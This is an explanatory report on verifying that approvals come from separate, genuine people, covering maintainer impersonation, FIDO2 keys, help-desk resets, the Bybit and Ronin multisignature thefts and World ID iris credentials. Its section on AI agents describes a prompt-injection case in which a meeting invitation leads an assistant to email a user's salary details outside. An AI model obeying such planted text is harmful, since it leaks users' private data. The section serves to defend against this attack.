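The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, identified similar attempts to manipulate maintainers elsewhere and warned that XZ Utils was probably not an isolated case. Przymus and Durieux report that several major projects reduced their reliance on outside code. Developers also released backseat-signed, a tool that helps verify that the Linux package users install came from the published source code that reviewers read. Przymus and Durieux list background checks on new maintainers and shared governance among the emerging practices, but most of their concrete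 examples involve checking code rather than people.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* goes further and proposes a collection of certified software that requires review by several parties, monitors contributors' behaviour and publicly records every signature. The reviewers would still need to be different people, and a public record of signatures from Jia Tan and Hans Jansen would not have shown whether the two accounts belonged to different people.

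Projects including Linux, Fedora and LLVM (a set of programming tools) have also written rules about AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that popular projects mostly allow AI assistance but largely forbid agents that work without human supervision. The bans give maintainers a clear reason to reject an openly automated account, but an operator who is already pretending to be several people will probably ignore them.

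Douceur's theorem implies that an open project cannot reliably count people by watching accounts, and even the owner of a verified account can rent it out. A project can still be careful about the few accounts that can publish releases. Before granting that right, a maintainer could insist on meeting the newcomer, as the maintainer in Nealon's sample did. This would prevent some honest people who need to stay anonymous from publishing releases, but they could still contribute code for others to review and release.

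## Hardware security keys and the help desks that can reset them

A maintainer who has met a newcomer in person still needs to know, a year later, that nobody else has taken over the newcomer's account. Attackers often take over accounts by *phishing*, or tricking people into giving away their login details, for example on a fake login page. In July 2022, employees at two American technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, typed their passwords into fake pages set up by the same phishing campaign. The attackers got into Twilio's systems but not Cloudflare's, because a Cloudflare login also required a hardware security key.

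### The same trick at two companies

At least 76 Cloudflare employees received text messages in less than a minute on 20 July, according to Cloudflare (2022). The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page at a web address the attackers had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. Three employees entered their passwords.

The fake page also asked for a one-time code, the short number that many companies send by text or show in an app as a second check. It immediately sent the attackers whatever people typed, so they could have used a code on the real site before it expired. But Cloudflare's staff had no codes to enter, because the company had accepted only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021. According to Cloudflare's records, the attackers tried to log in with the correct passwords but failed because they didn't have the keys.

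The attackers did get into Twilio, which sells messaging and calling services to other businesses. They sent hundreds of texts to its current and former employees, posing as the IT department, and used the logins they stole to reach internal tools. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) puts the final number of affected customers at 209 out of more than 270,000. The attackers also got into the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for one-time codes, and registered extra devices to them. Twilio removed the devices and gave all its employees FIDO2 security keys, the type Cloudflare used.

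Cloudflare sells the software it used to enforce the key requirement, so it had a commercial reason to praise the result. But the failed logins are direct evidence that the keys stopped the attackers, and Twilio reached the same conclusion.

Training would have been a weaker defence. If each of n employees has a probability p of entering a password, the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

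Three people out of 76 is about 4%. If each of 76 people has a 4% chance of giving up a password, the attackers have a better than 95% chance of getting at least one. Training that cut each person's chance to 1% would still leave the attackers a 53% chance.

### How a FIDO2 login works

FIDO2 is a set of standards for logging in with cryptographic keys. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) sets out the part that websites and browsers follow. (W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, develops standards for the web.)

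An employee first registers the security key with the website. The device then creates a pair of linked numbers for that site alone. The *private key* normally stays on the device, and the website stores the *public key* with the employee's account. The public key can check signatures but not make them, so a thief who copied the website's database could not use the stolen data to log in.

Each later login has five steps:

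1. The website sends a *challenge*, a new random number that is too long to guess.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device, together with the address of the website it is actually connected to.
3. The device searches for a private key that it created for that address. If it has none, the login stops.
4. The user touches the device and, if the website requires it, enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint.
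5. The device signs the response, and the website checks it with the stored public key.

In simplified form, the device computes

signature = Sign(private key; challenge, website address, touch or PIN)

The new challenge stops an attacker from reusing an old signature, and the website address protects against the false page. At Cloudflare, the browser would have given the device the attackers' address, and no employee's device held a key for that address. Employees didn't need to notice that the address was wrong, and they had no code to type in or read out to a caller.

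A cloned voice or a fake face on a video call doesn't help an attacker get past a hardware security key, because no step relies on a person recognizing someone. Some devices accept the owner's face instead of a PIN, but an attacker with a convincing forgery would also need the device. NIST points out that faces and fingerprints are not secrets, since anyone can photograph a face. Its authentication guidelines, SP 800-63B-4 (2025), therefore allow them only in combination with a physical device and ban voice comparison.

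Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) concluded in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* that phishing resistance largely holds up and that successful attacks take substantial effort and resources. Malicious software on an employee's computer may still try to use a key that is plugged in, though requiring a touch for each login makes this harder. A fraudster can also persuade an employee to log in normally and send money, as happened at Arup.

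### One device or many copies

A *passkey* is a FIDO2 login key, often stored on a phone or laptop instead of a separate device. Some passkeys stay on one device, while others are *synced*, meaning software copies the encrypted private key to a cloud account and from there to the owner's other devices. Both kinds resist fake login pages.

| | Key bound to one device | Synced passkey |
|---|---|---|
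| The owner loses the device | Needs a spare key or account recovery | Can restore the passkey from the cloud |
| A thief takes over the owner's cloud account | The key stays safe | The thief may get a copy |
| The owner wants to share it | Must hand over the device or let someone else unlock it | Can give someone else a copy, with some products |
| NIST's highest authentication level | Allowed if the hardware meets the other requirements | Not allowed |

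The main concern for an approval rule is that approvers may share their credentials. A director who lends a security key to an assistant cannot use it until the assistant returns it. If the director shares a copy of a passkey instead, both of them can approve payments in the director's name, and the log will not show which of them did. According to NIST, employers can limit this copying with software that manages staff devices, but public websites have no similar protection. Websites can still read a marker that shows whether a passkey can be copied, so approval software could reject passkeys that can be.

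The highest of NIST's three authentication levels requires:

- a phishing-resistant login with a private key that nobody can export from protected hardware
- a second factor, such as a PIN, a fingerprint or a password
- a deliberate action by the user, such as a touch, at every login
- a new login at least every 12 hours, and preferably after 15 minutes without activity

At the middle level, an organisation must offer a phishing-resistant method but can let users choose one-time codes instead. US federal agencies must require phishing-resistant logins from their own staff. A private company could apply the highest level only to its approvers and ask for a new signature at each approval. Otherwise, one login could cover several approvals, including any made by a colleague using the approver's unlocked computer.

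### The attack on Marks & Spencer

When an employee loses a security key and asks to regain access, someone has to verify that the request comes from that employee. In many companies, the help desk does this. A caller who persuades the help desk to register a new key can produce valid signatures from then on. A cloned voice won't get an attacker past the login page, but it helps on this call, particularly if the help-desk worker has never met the employee.

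Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S), told members of parliament in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that attackers got in on 17 April 2025 through "sophisticated impersonation". They posed as a particular person and supplied that person's details. A third party was also involved. M&S noticed the intrusion two days later.

Norman did not mention a help desk. A commentary from King's College London says the attackers seem to have persuaded a contractor's support desk to reset the password of an account with administrator rights. Slides from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also list help-desk impersonation, but describe the attackers as posing as IT support staff. The slides give February as the suspected date of entry. The impersonation is well established, but it is less clear whether the attackers deceived support staff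 or pretended to be them.

M&S already used two-factor authentication, and Norman didn't explain how the attackers got past it. Nothing he told the committee suggests the account had a hardware key. The attack therefore shows the danger of impersonation, and probably of help-desk resets, but not a failure of FIDO2.

M&S estimated that the attack would cost it £300 million in profit before insurance and other recoveries, about a third of the £870 million it had made the year before. DIGIT reported that M&S expected to claim back more than a third of the £300 million from insurance. M&S took no online orders for more than six weeks, according to TheIndustry.fashion's *M&S cyber attackers may have worked with Asia-based DragonForce, MPs hear* (2025), and Norman estimated that it lost roughly £10 million in profit for each week offline. The attackers also stole customer data. Van Rompaey (2026)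 reported in *Marks & Spencer not yet fully recovered from cyberattack* that M&S's profits in November 2026 were improving but still below their level before the attack.

Over the previous two or three years, the company had tripled its cybersecurity staff to 80 and doubled its spending. But about 50,000 people, including contractors, worked on its systems, and Norman said an attacker had to be lucky with only one of them.

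### Why recovery limits the value of a key

Let a be the chance that an attacker gets through an account's normal login, and r the chance of getting through its recovery process. If the two are independent, an attacker who tries both succeeds with probability

P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − r)

Suppose a company uses one-time codes (a = 5%) and has a fairly careful help desk (r = 2%). The risk is 6.9%. Hardware keys that cut a to 0.1% reduce the total to 2.1%, nearly all of it from the help desk. Even a perfect key could not reduce it below 2%. Making recovery as strong as the login (r = 0.1%) reduces the risk to 0.2%. These percentages are illustrative, but any company that strengthens its logins and leaves recovery alone cannot reduce its total risk below r.

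Another problem with approval rules is that one help desk often serves all the approvers. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a help-desk worker who can reset three approvers' accounts can supply all three approvals alone. A caller who deceives this worker three times can do the same. NIST lists collusion between support staff and attackers as a threat. When a company counts its approvers, it should also count everyone who can reset their accounts.

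### NIST's recovery rules

NIST calls recovery the weak point of many authentication systems, partly because the cost of call centres pushes organisations towards cheaper and less secure methods. SP 800-63B-4 came out in July 2025, three months after the M&S attack, although NIST had been working on it for much longer. It describes four main ways to recover an account:

- The user enters a recovery code that they saved earlier, for example on paper.
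- The provider sends a code to an address it has on file.
- The provider sends a code to a trusted associate whom the user has chosen.
- The user repeats part of the identity proofing process.

For accounts at the middle authentication level, the user needs two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a login method that still works, or a repeat of identity proofing. The same rules apply at the highest level, except that if the provider originally proofed the user at the strictest identity level, it must compare the user's face or another biometric with the sample it took at the on-site session.

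People who have strong keys but went through weaker identity proofing are still vulnerable, because two codes are enough to recover their accounts and a convincing caller could talk them into reading out both. NIST does not count typed login codes as phishing-resistant, for much the same reason. A company that buys hardware keys for its approvers should also pay for the strictest identity proofing, or the recovery process will undo much of the keys' benefit.

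The provider must also notify the user after every recovery, with instructions for reporting one they didn't request. At the highest level, it must send a letter as well as electronic messages. A letter alone could take longer to arrive than the two days M&S took to find its attackers. The provider must also notify users, by a separate route, when someone adds a new login device to their account. This could alert people in the position of the 93 Authy users.

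NIST lets organisations use other recovery methods if they base them on a documented risk analysis, so a company could still let a support agent recover accounts over the phone if it judged the risk acceptable. *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026), by the commercial adviser Databarracks, draws a firmer lesson from the M&S attack and makes securing service-desk processes one of its main recommendations.

### What a signature proves about an approval

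A valid signature on an approval shows that someone used a private key enrolled for that account. If the system requires a touch or a PIN, it also shows that someone touched the device or knew the PIN.

A successful login with a hardware key does not show that the person using it is the one the organisation enrolled. W3C treats several people who share a device as a single user, and some devices let more than one person register a fingerprint. If identity proofing failed at hiring, the company may have issued the key to an impostor.

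Two keys may also belong to the same person. One person can have several accounts, and a single security key creates a separate key pair for each of them, so two approvals from the same device can look unrelated. NIST advises public services to let several people register the same device, because families share phones. That is sensible for a tax website, but not for a system that needs approvals from separate people.

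A security key produces the same signature whether a director signs willingly or under threat. NIST says authentication can do virtually nothing about users who deliberately collude with attackers. The signature also doesn't show what the director thought they were approving, since an intruder can make the screen display a false transaction.

### Closing part of the gap

Better enrolment can help with the first two problems. A company can buy the keys itself, record their serial numbers, and refuse to enrol one key for two approvers. This would catch a shared key, but not a person who collects two keys under two names. Comparing each new approver's biometric sample with those of existing approvers could catch that person.

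Handing approvers their security keys in person is safer than mailing them. In one of W3C's examples, an employer mails out a key that is ready to use and sends a temporary PIN separately. Someone who steals the parcel still lacks the PIN, but an impostor on the payroll receives both.

The simplest way to improve recovery is to make it less often necessary. NIST recommends that users have at least two means of authentication. Each approver could register two security keys on the first day and keep the spare in a safe. An approver who lost one key could then log in with the other, cancel the missing key and register a replacement without calling the help desk.

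If both keys are gone, the ordinary help desk should not be able to restore approval rights. The company could require an in-person meeting with two members of staff, neither of them an approver, who compare the person with the stored biometric sample. It could then immediately notify the account owner and the other approvers, using contact details already on file, and wait three days before restoring approval rights. An impostor would have to deceive both staff members in person, and would still fail if anyone who received the notice objected.

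The wait causes little disruption under a 3-of-5 rule, because four approvers remain. Under a 2-of-2 rule, one lost key stops every payment, and staff will soon feel pressure to skip the checks. A company with a 2-of-2 rule should appoint and enrol a substitute in advance.

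## The Bybit theft: real signers shown a false transaction

On 21 February 2025, three executives of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's accounts. They were real, separate people using genuine keys. But the website they used showed them the routine transfer while sending a different transaction to their keys for signing, and thieves took about $1.5 billion.

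### How a multisignature wallet works

Anyone who obtains the private key to an ordinary cryptocurrency account can empty it. A *multisignature wallet* has n private keys, usually held by different people, and moving funds requires signatures from at least k of them on the same transaction. On Ethereum, the network Bybit was using, a program called a *smart contract* controls the funds and checks the signatures. No clerk or bank can waive the signature requirement or reverse a bad payment.

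Bybit kept reserves of ether, Ethereum's currency, in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay off the internet. The wallet required three signatures for a transfer, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). Bybit regularly moved some of this ether to a "warm" wallet for everyday use. Its staff prepared these transfers and collected the signatures on Safe{Wallet}, a free website run by an outside supplier, Safe.

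### What the signers saw

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was at home in Singapore that night. He and two other executives had to sign because nobody at Bybit could make such a transfer alone, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), reprinted from the New York Times. Half an hour after he signed, the chief financial officer called to tell him all the ether was gone.

CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarises a livestream in which Zhou described his part two hours after the theft. He was the last to sign. The page showed the correct destination and details, and its web address was Safe's. He then approved the transaction on his hardware wallet, a small device that keeps the private key, without checking the details on its screen. Checking the web address would have exposed the fake login pages used against Twilio and Cloudflare, but not this attack, because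 the attackers had altered the real site.

The attackers compromised a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February, according to the preliminary findings in heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that they worked during the developer's usual hours to avoid notice. They used this access to change the code that Safe's page ran in visitors' browsers. The page still worked normally for other users, but when one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer from the cold wallet, it substituted a different transaction. It restored the original details after each signature, so Rivas and colleagues infer that the next signer saw an ordinary transfer waiting for approval.

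The transaction the signers actually signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the attackers. It moved no money itself, but the attackers then took the wallet's contents, including 401,347 ether, without needing any more signatures.

The attackers removed the altered code from Safe's site two minutes after the theft, but investigators from the security company Sygnia found copies that browsers had saved (Sikder, 2025, *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*). Some of what happened is still unknown because the attackers also deleted their malware and the record of their commands from the developer's laptop.

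The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers whose activity the bureau calls "TraderTraitor". Bybit (2026) reports that by August 2026 it had recovered about $48.4 million, or 3% of the stolen money, and that exchanges and other custodians had frozen roughly $30.5 million more. Fideuram, whose stolen money first went through banks, recovered more than half.

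### Three signatures and one display

Investigators at Sygnia traced the theft to a single cause, malicious code from Safe's systems, and found no break-in at Bybit, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. On the day of the theft, the attackers had appeared to have broken into several signers' devices, as Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) described. That would have been much harder, because they would have had to succeed against three people.

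This was a nearly pure common-cause failure. All three signers relied on the same page, so β in the earlier shared-cause calculation was close to 1, as it was in Arup's video call. If Bybit had required ten signatures, that page could have misled all ten signers.

Bybit pointed out that its own infrastructure was intact, and the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) stated that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's smart contracts or source code. Both statements can be true. The source code was sound, but the copy running in the signers' browsers was different, much as the XZ Utils package that people downloaded differed from the code on GitHub. Bybit had also chosen to rely on one supplier's page to show all its signers what they were approving. Zhou told the New York Times that he should have paid more attention to this area.

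Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers were *blind signing*, or approving data on their hardware wallets without reading it. Some devices cannot display such a transaction in readable form. On a device that can, an attentive signer might have noticed that the destination had changed and that the amount was zero. But the harmful part was a long string of code and a single digit that had changed from 0 to 1. The 1 allowed an outside program to run with the wallet's full powers. Even a signer who knew what the 1 meant might have approved the transaction, because Bybit had legitimately signed a similar-looking one in January. Zhou skipped a check that might have worked, but it was too unreliable to depend on for protecting $1.5 billion.

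### Ronin's five keys

In March 2022, thieves also got past a multisignature rule at Ronin, but without showing anyone a false transaction. Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity, and its "bridge" let players move money to and from Ethereum. Nine computers called validators each held a key, and the bridge paid out a withdrawal if five of them signed. The thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a digital dollar, together worth around $540 million at the time.

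Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators, so an attacker who got into its systems needed only one more signature. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to the Axie DAO, an organisation connected with the game. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, the DAO had given Sky Mavis permission to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). The attacker tricked one Sky Mavis employee, gained access to the company's four keys that way, and used the old permission to get the DAO's signature.

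The earlier formula for duplicate accounts, k − m + 1, also applies here. One company held four keys, so the 5-of-9 rule required only 5 − 4 + 1 = 2 parties. The forgotten permission raised m to five, so one party was enough. Counting the keys and the several organisations that held them would not have revealed this without also checking who could use each key.

Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, so an attacker with the same five keys would have needed three more. The higher threshold also means that withdrawals stop whenever two of the nine validators are out of action. Sky Mavis also began adding validators, with a long-term goal of more than 100, but these help only if other organisations run them.

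Software produced the signatures, and no person had to look at a withdrawal, however large. Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later, when a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. In Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the company admitted that it had no proper system for tracking large outflows and promised that withdrawals this large would need human involvement in future.

### What would have stopped the theft from Bybit

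Giving each signer a separate computer would not have helped, because every computer would have loaded the same page. Separate computers don't guarantee much against other attacks either. In an earlier theft from the cryptocurrency project Radiant, which The Block puts at $50 million, the attackers compromised several developers' laptops. The screens showed the familiar Safe page while the developers' hardware wallets signed something else. A computer used only for approvals, and never for email, would be harder to compromise. It would also need to get the transaction details from somewhere other than the page the other signers use.

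*Decoding the transaction on the signing device* would probably have worked. The device has to receive the real transaction in order to sign it, so it can show what an altered web page conceals, provided it can translate the code. Suppose a signer has a 5% chance of spotting a problem in raw code, and a 60% chance if the device displays "give an unknown program control of this wallet". If three signers check separately, the chance that at least one spots it is

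1 − 0.95³ = 14% with raw code

1 − 0.4³ = 94% with the plain sentence

These percentages are invented, but they show why the display matters more than the number of signers. It was hard for existing devices to produce such a sentence because Safe's contract allowed almost any operation, including operations nested inside others. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit should have used a simpler contract that could only make transfers. Its transactions would have been easy to display, and it would have lacked the function the attackers used.

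A second software supplier might have stopped the theft even if nobody noticed anything wrong. Suppose the third signer had read and signed the pending transaction in another company's program. If Rivas and colleagues are right that Safe's records still held the original details, this signer would have signed the genuine transfer, leaving the attackers with only two of the three signatures they needed. Bybit would have had to require at least one signature from each program. Otherwise, the attackers could have waited for a third signer who used Safe's page.

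Software could also have compared the signatures with the transaction on display. Safe's server apparently accepted signatures that did not match the transaction details stored with them, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that it now rejects them. This blocks the method used against Bybit, but an attacker who controls the page could still show signers a false description of the stored transaction.

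Another safeguard is an *independent policy check*, a program that rejects any transaction outside a fixed list of destinations and operations. Zealynx recommends restricting cold wallets to approved destination addresses and limiting how fast they can pay out. The attackers' program would not have been on Bybit's list. But the check must be able to block a transaction no matter who submits it, for example by holding a key whose signature the wallet always requires. The attackers submitted the signed transaction to Ethereum themselves, so they would have bypassed a check built into Bybit's own sending process.

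*Delays and spending limits* have to account for changes to the wallet's own rules as well as payments. A limit of $50 million a day on transfers, for example, would not have applied to Bybit's transaction, which transferred nothing. The transaction replaced the wallet's program, which would also have removed the limit. With a 24-hour wait on such changes, and an alert sent to staff who do not use Safe's page, Bybit would have had a day to cancel.

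Ronin's rebuilt bridge has delays of this kind for payments. FXStreet's *Battle-hardened Ronin Bridge to Axie reopens following $600M hack* (2022) reports that withdrawals above $10 million need signatures from 90% of the validators and go through a seven-day review. The theft of March 2022 went unnoticed for six days, but a seven-day delay would not have stopped it unless someone carried out the review. Sky Mavis learned of the theft because the money was missing and a user complained. If the bridge had only held the withdrawals for a week, the money would still have been there, the user would have had nothing to complain about, and the bridge would have paid the thieves on the eighth day.

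### Approval prompts for AI agents

People who use AI agents now face a version of the signers' problem many times a day. An agent that can send emails, change files or make payments often stops to ask its user for permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how such systems decide what an agent may do. It criticises the usual question, "allow this action?", because the person answering cannot see what authority they are lending, or to whom.

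Security researchers call the underlying weakness the *confused deputy problem*, in which a program with legitimate powers is tricked into using them for somebody else. An agent is prone to this because it reads instructions from its user and text from strangers in the same stream. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one of the invitations contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. If the assistant then asks "Allow me to send an email?", the user, who is expecting a summary, may well say yes and so become a confused deputy too.

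Surapani and colleagues list what a useful prompt should show. Applied to this example, it would look roughly like this:

| What the prompt shows | In the example |
|---|---|
| The operation and the service | Send a message through the email system |
| The details | The outside address and the text of the message |
| The kind of data involved | Salary information |
| What influenced the request | A sentence in a meeting invitation |
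| The authority the user has given | Reading this week's calendar |
| The choices | Approve once, narrow the permission, edit the details, or refuse |

The fourth and fifth rows reveal the deception. In the paper's recommended design, the user would see this only after the system had blocked the email. A program outside the AI model checks each action against the task, and reading a calendar does not involve sending messages. The program does not have to recognise the sentence in the invitation as malicious.

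Long prompts take time to read, and people who see too many start approving them mechanically or tick a box to stop being asked. Someone with 20 minutes a day for approvals can give 200 prompts six seconds each, or 10 prompts two minutes each. Surapani and colleagues would let low-risk reading go ahead with a log, have software check medium-risk operations, and ask the user only about payments, deletions, outside messages, new permissions and changes to live software. With too few prompts, however, the user may not be asked until an irreversible transaction is ready to go. The researchers say how often to prompt users is an open research question, and they did not test their proposed prompt on users.

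Surapani and colleagues also think that no additional cryptography can make a signature prove that the signer understood and intended the result. In the Bybit theft, the three signatures were valid, but none of the signers intended the result.

The separate program should fill in the table directly from the request that the service will carry out. If the agent describes its own action instead, a misled agent can produce a misleading prompt, and the user is in the same position as Bybit's Zhou in front of Safe's page. An organisation that wants two people to approve an agent's riskiest actions should not give both of them the same summary. One could read the prompt while the other opens the payment or the file in the system where the change will happen.

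## World ID: proving uniqueness with an iris scan

Having two overseers check an AI agent's riskiest actions helps only if they are different people. World ID is a personhood credential meant to establish this, even among strangers. The project issues it to anyone whose irises are not already in its database.

Sam Altman, Max Novendstern and Alex Blania conceived the project, formerly called Worldcoin, and the company Tools for Humanity develops the technology. In April 2026 the project reported that nearly 18 million people in 160 countries had enrolled. Proof of Talk, a conference organiser, notes that the company's figure is unaudited.

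### From an eye to a one-time identifier

To enrol, a person first visits an *Orb*, a ball-shaped camera with a human operator nearby. Cryptography Engineering's *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin* describes how the Orb photographs the irises (the coloured rings around the pupils) and tests whether the eyes belong to a living person. Software inside the Orb then turns the iris pattern into an *iris code*, a string of zeros and ones.

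World's code is 12,800 bits long, according to TACEO's *MPC for Iris Code Uniqueness*, by a company that helped build the matching system. A second string, the mask, marks parts of the scan to ignore, such as places where an eyelash covers the iris. Two scans of the same eye rarely give identical codes, so the software measures how much they differ:

distance = differing bits ÷ bits usable in both scans

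If the masks leave 10,000 usable bits and 2,000 of them differ, the distance is 0.2. Codes from different eyes disagree on about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. *Quick Primer*, by John Daugman, who invented iris codes, adds that heads and cameras tilt, so the software has to slide one code along the other to compare them at several rotations and keep the best match. A distance below a fixed threshold means the two scans probably show the same eye.

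The system compares a newcomer's code with every code on file. If it finds a match, the person has enrolled before and gets no second World ID. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) reports a speed of 50 million comparisons a second, enough to search 18 million codes in under half a second.

No single organisation holds a complete iris code. Several parties can split a secret number between them using a straight line on a graph. If the secret is 7, the line starts at height 7 and rises by the same random amount, say 4, at each step. Three parties receive the heights after one, two and three steps as their shares, which are 11, 15 and 19. One party alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through its point could have started at any height, but any two can work out the 7. The parties can also calculate with their shares. If each adds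 its shares of two hidden numbers, the results are shares of the sum. More complex calculations let the parties compare iris codes without reassembling any of them.

The version of World's protocol that the security firm Least Authority reviewed in *World* (2024) uses three parties, up from two. Those who hold or process the data include the software company Nethermind and universities in Germany, South Korea and the United States. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reports that neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation takes part in the computation, and that the parties reveal only whether there was a match. The published protocol assumes that most of the parties are honest and that all of them run the software correctly. If two of the three were dishonest, they could pool their shares, and even one party that falsified its calculations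 might let a duplicate through.

After enrolment, the person's phone can produce a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the user holds a valid World ID. The proof comes with a *nullifier*, a one-time identifier that depends on the user, the service and the action, as Docs.rs' *world id primitives* explains. In simplified form:

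nullifier = F(user's secret, service, action)

The function F always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can reverse it to identify the user. A fan who tries to claim a second ticket in the same sale produces the same nullifier and gets caught. A dating site receives an unrelated number from that fan, so the two businesses can't use nullifiers to link their records.

An approval system could use this to find duplicate accounts by asking each new approver for a proof tied to the action "register as an approver". The engineer with a current account and an old contractor account would produce the same nullifier twice, and the system would reject the second registration. The check would also work among strangers, provided nobody had two World IDs.

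### Error rates at 18 million people

Each newcomer faces N comparisons, one for every person already enrolled. If each comparison has a probability f of wrongly matching two different people, the chance that the system turns away an honest newcomer is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

which is about Nf when Nf is small. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, also by Daugman, gives f for his own iris codes at several thresholds. Lowering the threshold by 0.01 makes a false match nearly ten times less likely. World chooses its own code and threshold, so its rates may differ, but the published odds show how strict a search of this size has to be.

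| Threshold | False-match odds per comparison | Honest newcomers refused with 18 million enrolled | With 8 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1 in 4 million | 99% | Nearly all |
| 0.32 | 1 in 26 million | 50% | Nearly all |
| 0.31 | 1 in 185 million | 9% | Nearly all |
| 0.30 | 1 in 1.5 billion | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.29 | 1 in 13 billion | 0.14% | 46% |

Each newcomer's iris is compared with those of everyone already enrolled, so with 18 million people enrolled, an error rate of 1 in 4 million, though excellent for unlocking a phone, would turn away almost every newcomer. At 1 in 13 billion, the system refuses only about one newcomer in 700. Enrolling all 18 million at that rate would still produce roughly 12,000 false matches, because they form about 162 trillion pairs (N²/2).

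Requiring both irises to match would make false matches much rarer. If errors in the two eyes were independent, a false match rate of 1 in 4 million for one eye would become 1 in 16 trillion for both. Any shared cause of error, such as a faulty camera, would make the real rate higher.

A stricter threshold also makes the system more likely to miss someone who has enrolled before. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* warns that eye disorders may make iris recognition less accurate. For an approval rule, missing an earlier enrolment is the more serious error, because that person can then get a second World ID. When a login system fails to recognise its owner, the owner just tries again.

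### What Zoom, Docusign and Okta check

In April 2026 World announced integrations with several large companies. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that World had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up and wanted to grow.

The Zoom integration addresses the kind of fraud Arup suffered. It compares the photograph the Orb took at enrolment, a new selfie from the participant's phone, and the live video the other participants see. If all three match, a "Verified Human" badge appears. A host can require the check before people join, or request it during a call. The integration doesn't analyse sound.

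World said a match confirms that the person on the call is the verified human "who is expected". Zoom (2026) claims only that the participant is human and matches their own enrolment, and says that neither Zoom nor the other participants receive personal data. The badge therefore does not confirm a name. A fraudster with a genuine World ID could join as "Finance Director" and get a badge, but only by showing their own face.

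The check is still useful, because the recording that deceived Arup's employee should have failed it, and anyone who knew the finance chief would have noticed a stranger's face. But someone who had never met the finance chief might trust the badge too much. A company that uses it should tell staff that "Verified Human" doesn't confirm who the person is.

Docusign, which runs an electronic signature service, would let signers use World ID to prove that they are human. A contract usually needs a particular signatory, so the parties would still have to establish the signer's name in another way. Okta, which sells login systems, plans a product called Human Principal that would tell an online service whether an AI agent is acting for a person. The service could then limit how many requests each person's agents make. World ID would be one of several ways to verify the person. On its *Human Principal*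 page, Okta invites companies to join the test programme.

World and the software company Vercel also announced a tool that comes closer to an approval rule. It lets developers pause an AI agent's workflow until a human verifies themselves, and it records the verification. World calls this a provable record that a human was involved. But verification alone doesn't show that the human had the authority to approve the action or understood it, and Bybit's three signers could all have passed it.

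| Integration | What World ID contributes | Does it confirm a named approver? | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | The face on the call matches an enrolled face | No | Beta, according to Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings* |
| Docusign | The signer is human | No | Announced in April 2026 |
| Okta | A human stands behind an agent | No | Planned, with a beta programme |
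| Vercel | A human completed a step in a workflow | No | Live since April 2026 |

A company could link a World ID to a name by checking an employee's passport in person, watching the employee prove ownership of the World ID, and recording that both belong to the same person. The passport would establish who the employee is, and the World ID would help show that they had not already registered under another name.

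### Why use irises at all

Douceur showed that a large network of strangers needs some authority to count people. Governments could do this, but a dual national can hold two genuine passports, and some people have none. Nearly everyone has irises, and an iris database can cover many countries. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024), which describes a private search that World adopted, gives emergency aid as another use. The Red Cross wants to let everyone in need apply, but only once, because supplies are limited.

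Faces are a poor substitute for irises at this scale. In *BioBind*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested a face-recognition model at its original threshold. With only 1,645 people enrolled, it wrongly flagged 83% of newcomers as duplicates. A threshold strict enough for a million people would have missed more than 60% of repeat enrolments. The test used a 2018 model and web photographs of celebrities, so a modern system with good cameras should do better, but face recognition would still have to improve enormously to match Daugman's odds for irises.

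World ID also reveals less than a passport does. A website that limits each person to one vote receives a nullifier, but not a name or date of birth. This combination of accuracy and privacy is hard to match for counting strangers, if the Orb and the organisations behind it are trustworthy.

### Trusting the Orb

Someone who took control of an Orb could submit iris codes for people who don't exist. The search would probably accept them as new, because it only checks whether a code resembles an existing one. Splitting the database among universities doesn't prevent this, since the universities can only compare the codes the Orb sends. *The Orb's Eye*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, lists compromised Orbs among the project's national security risks.

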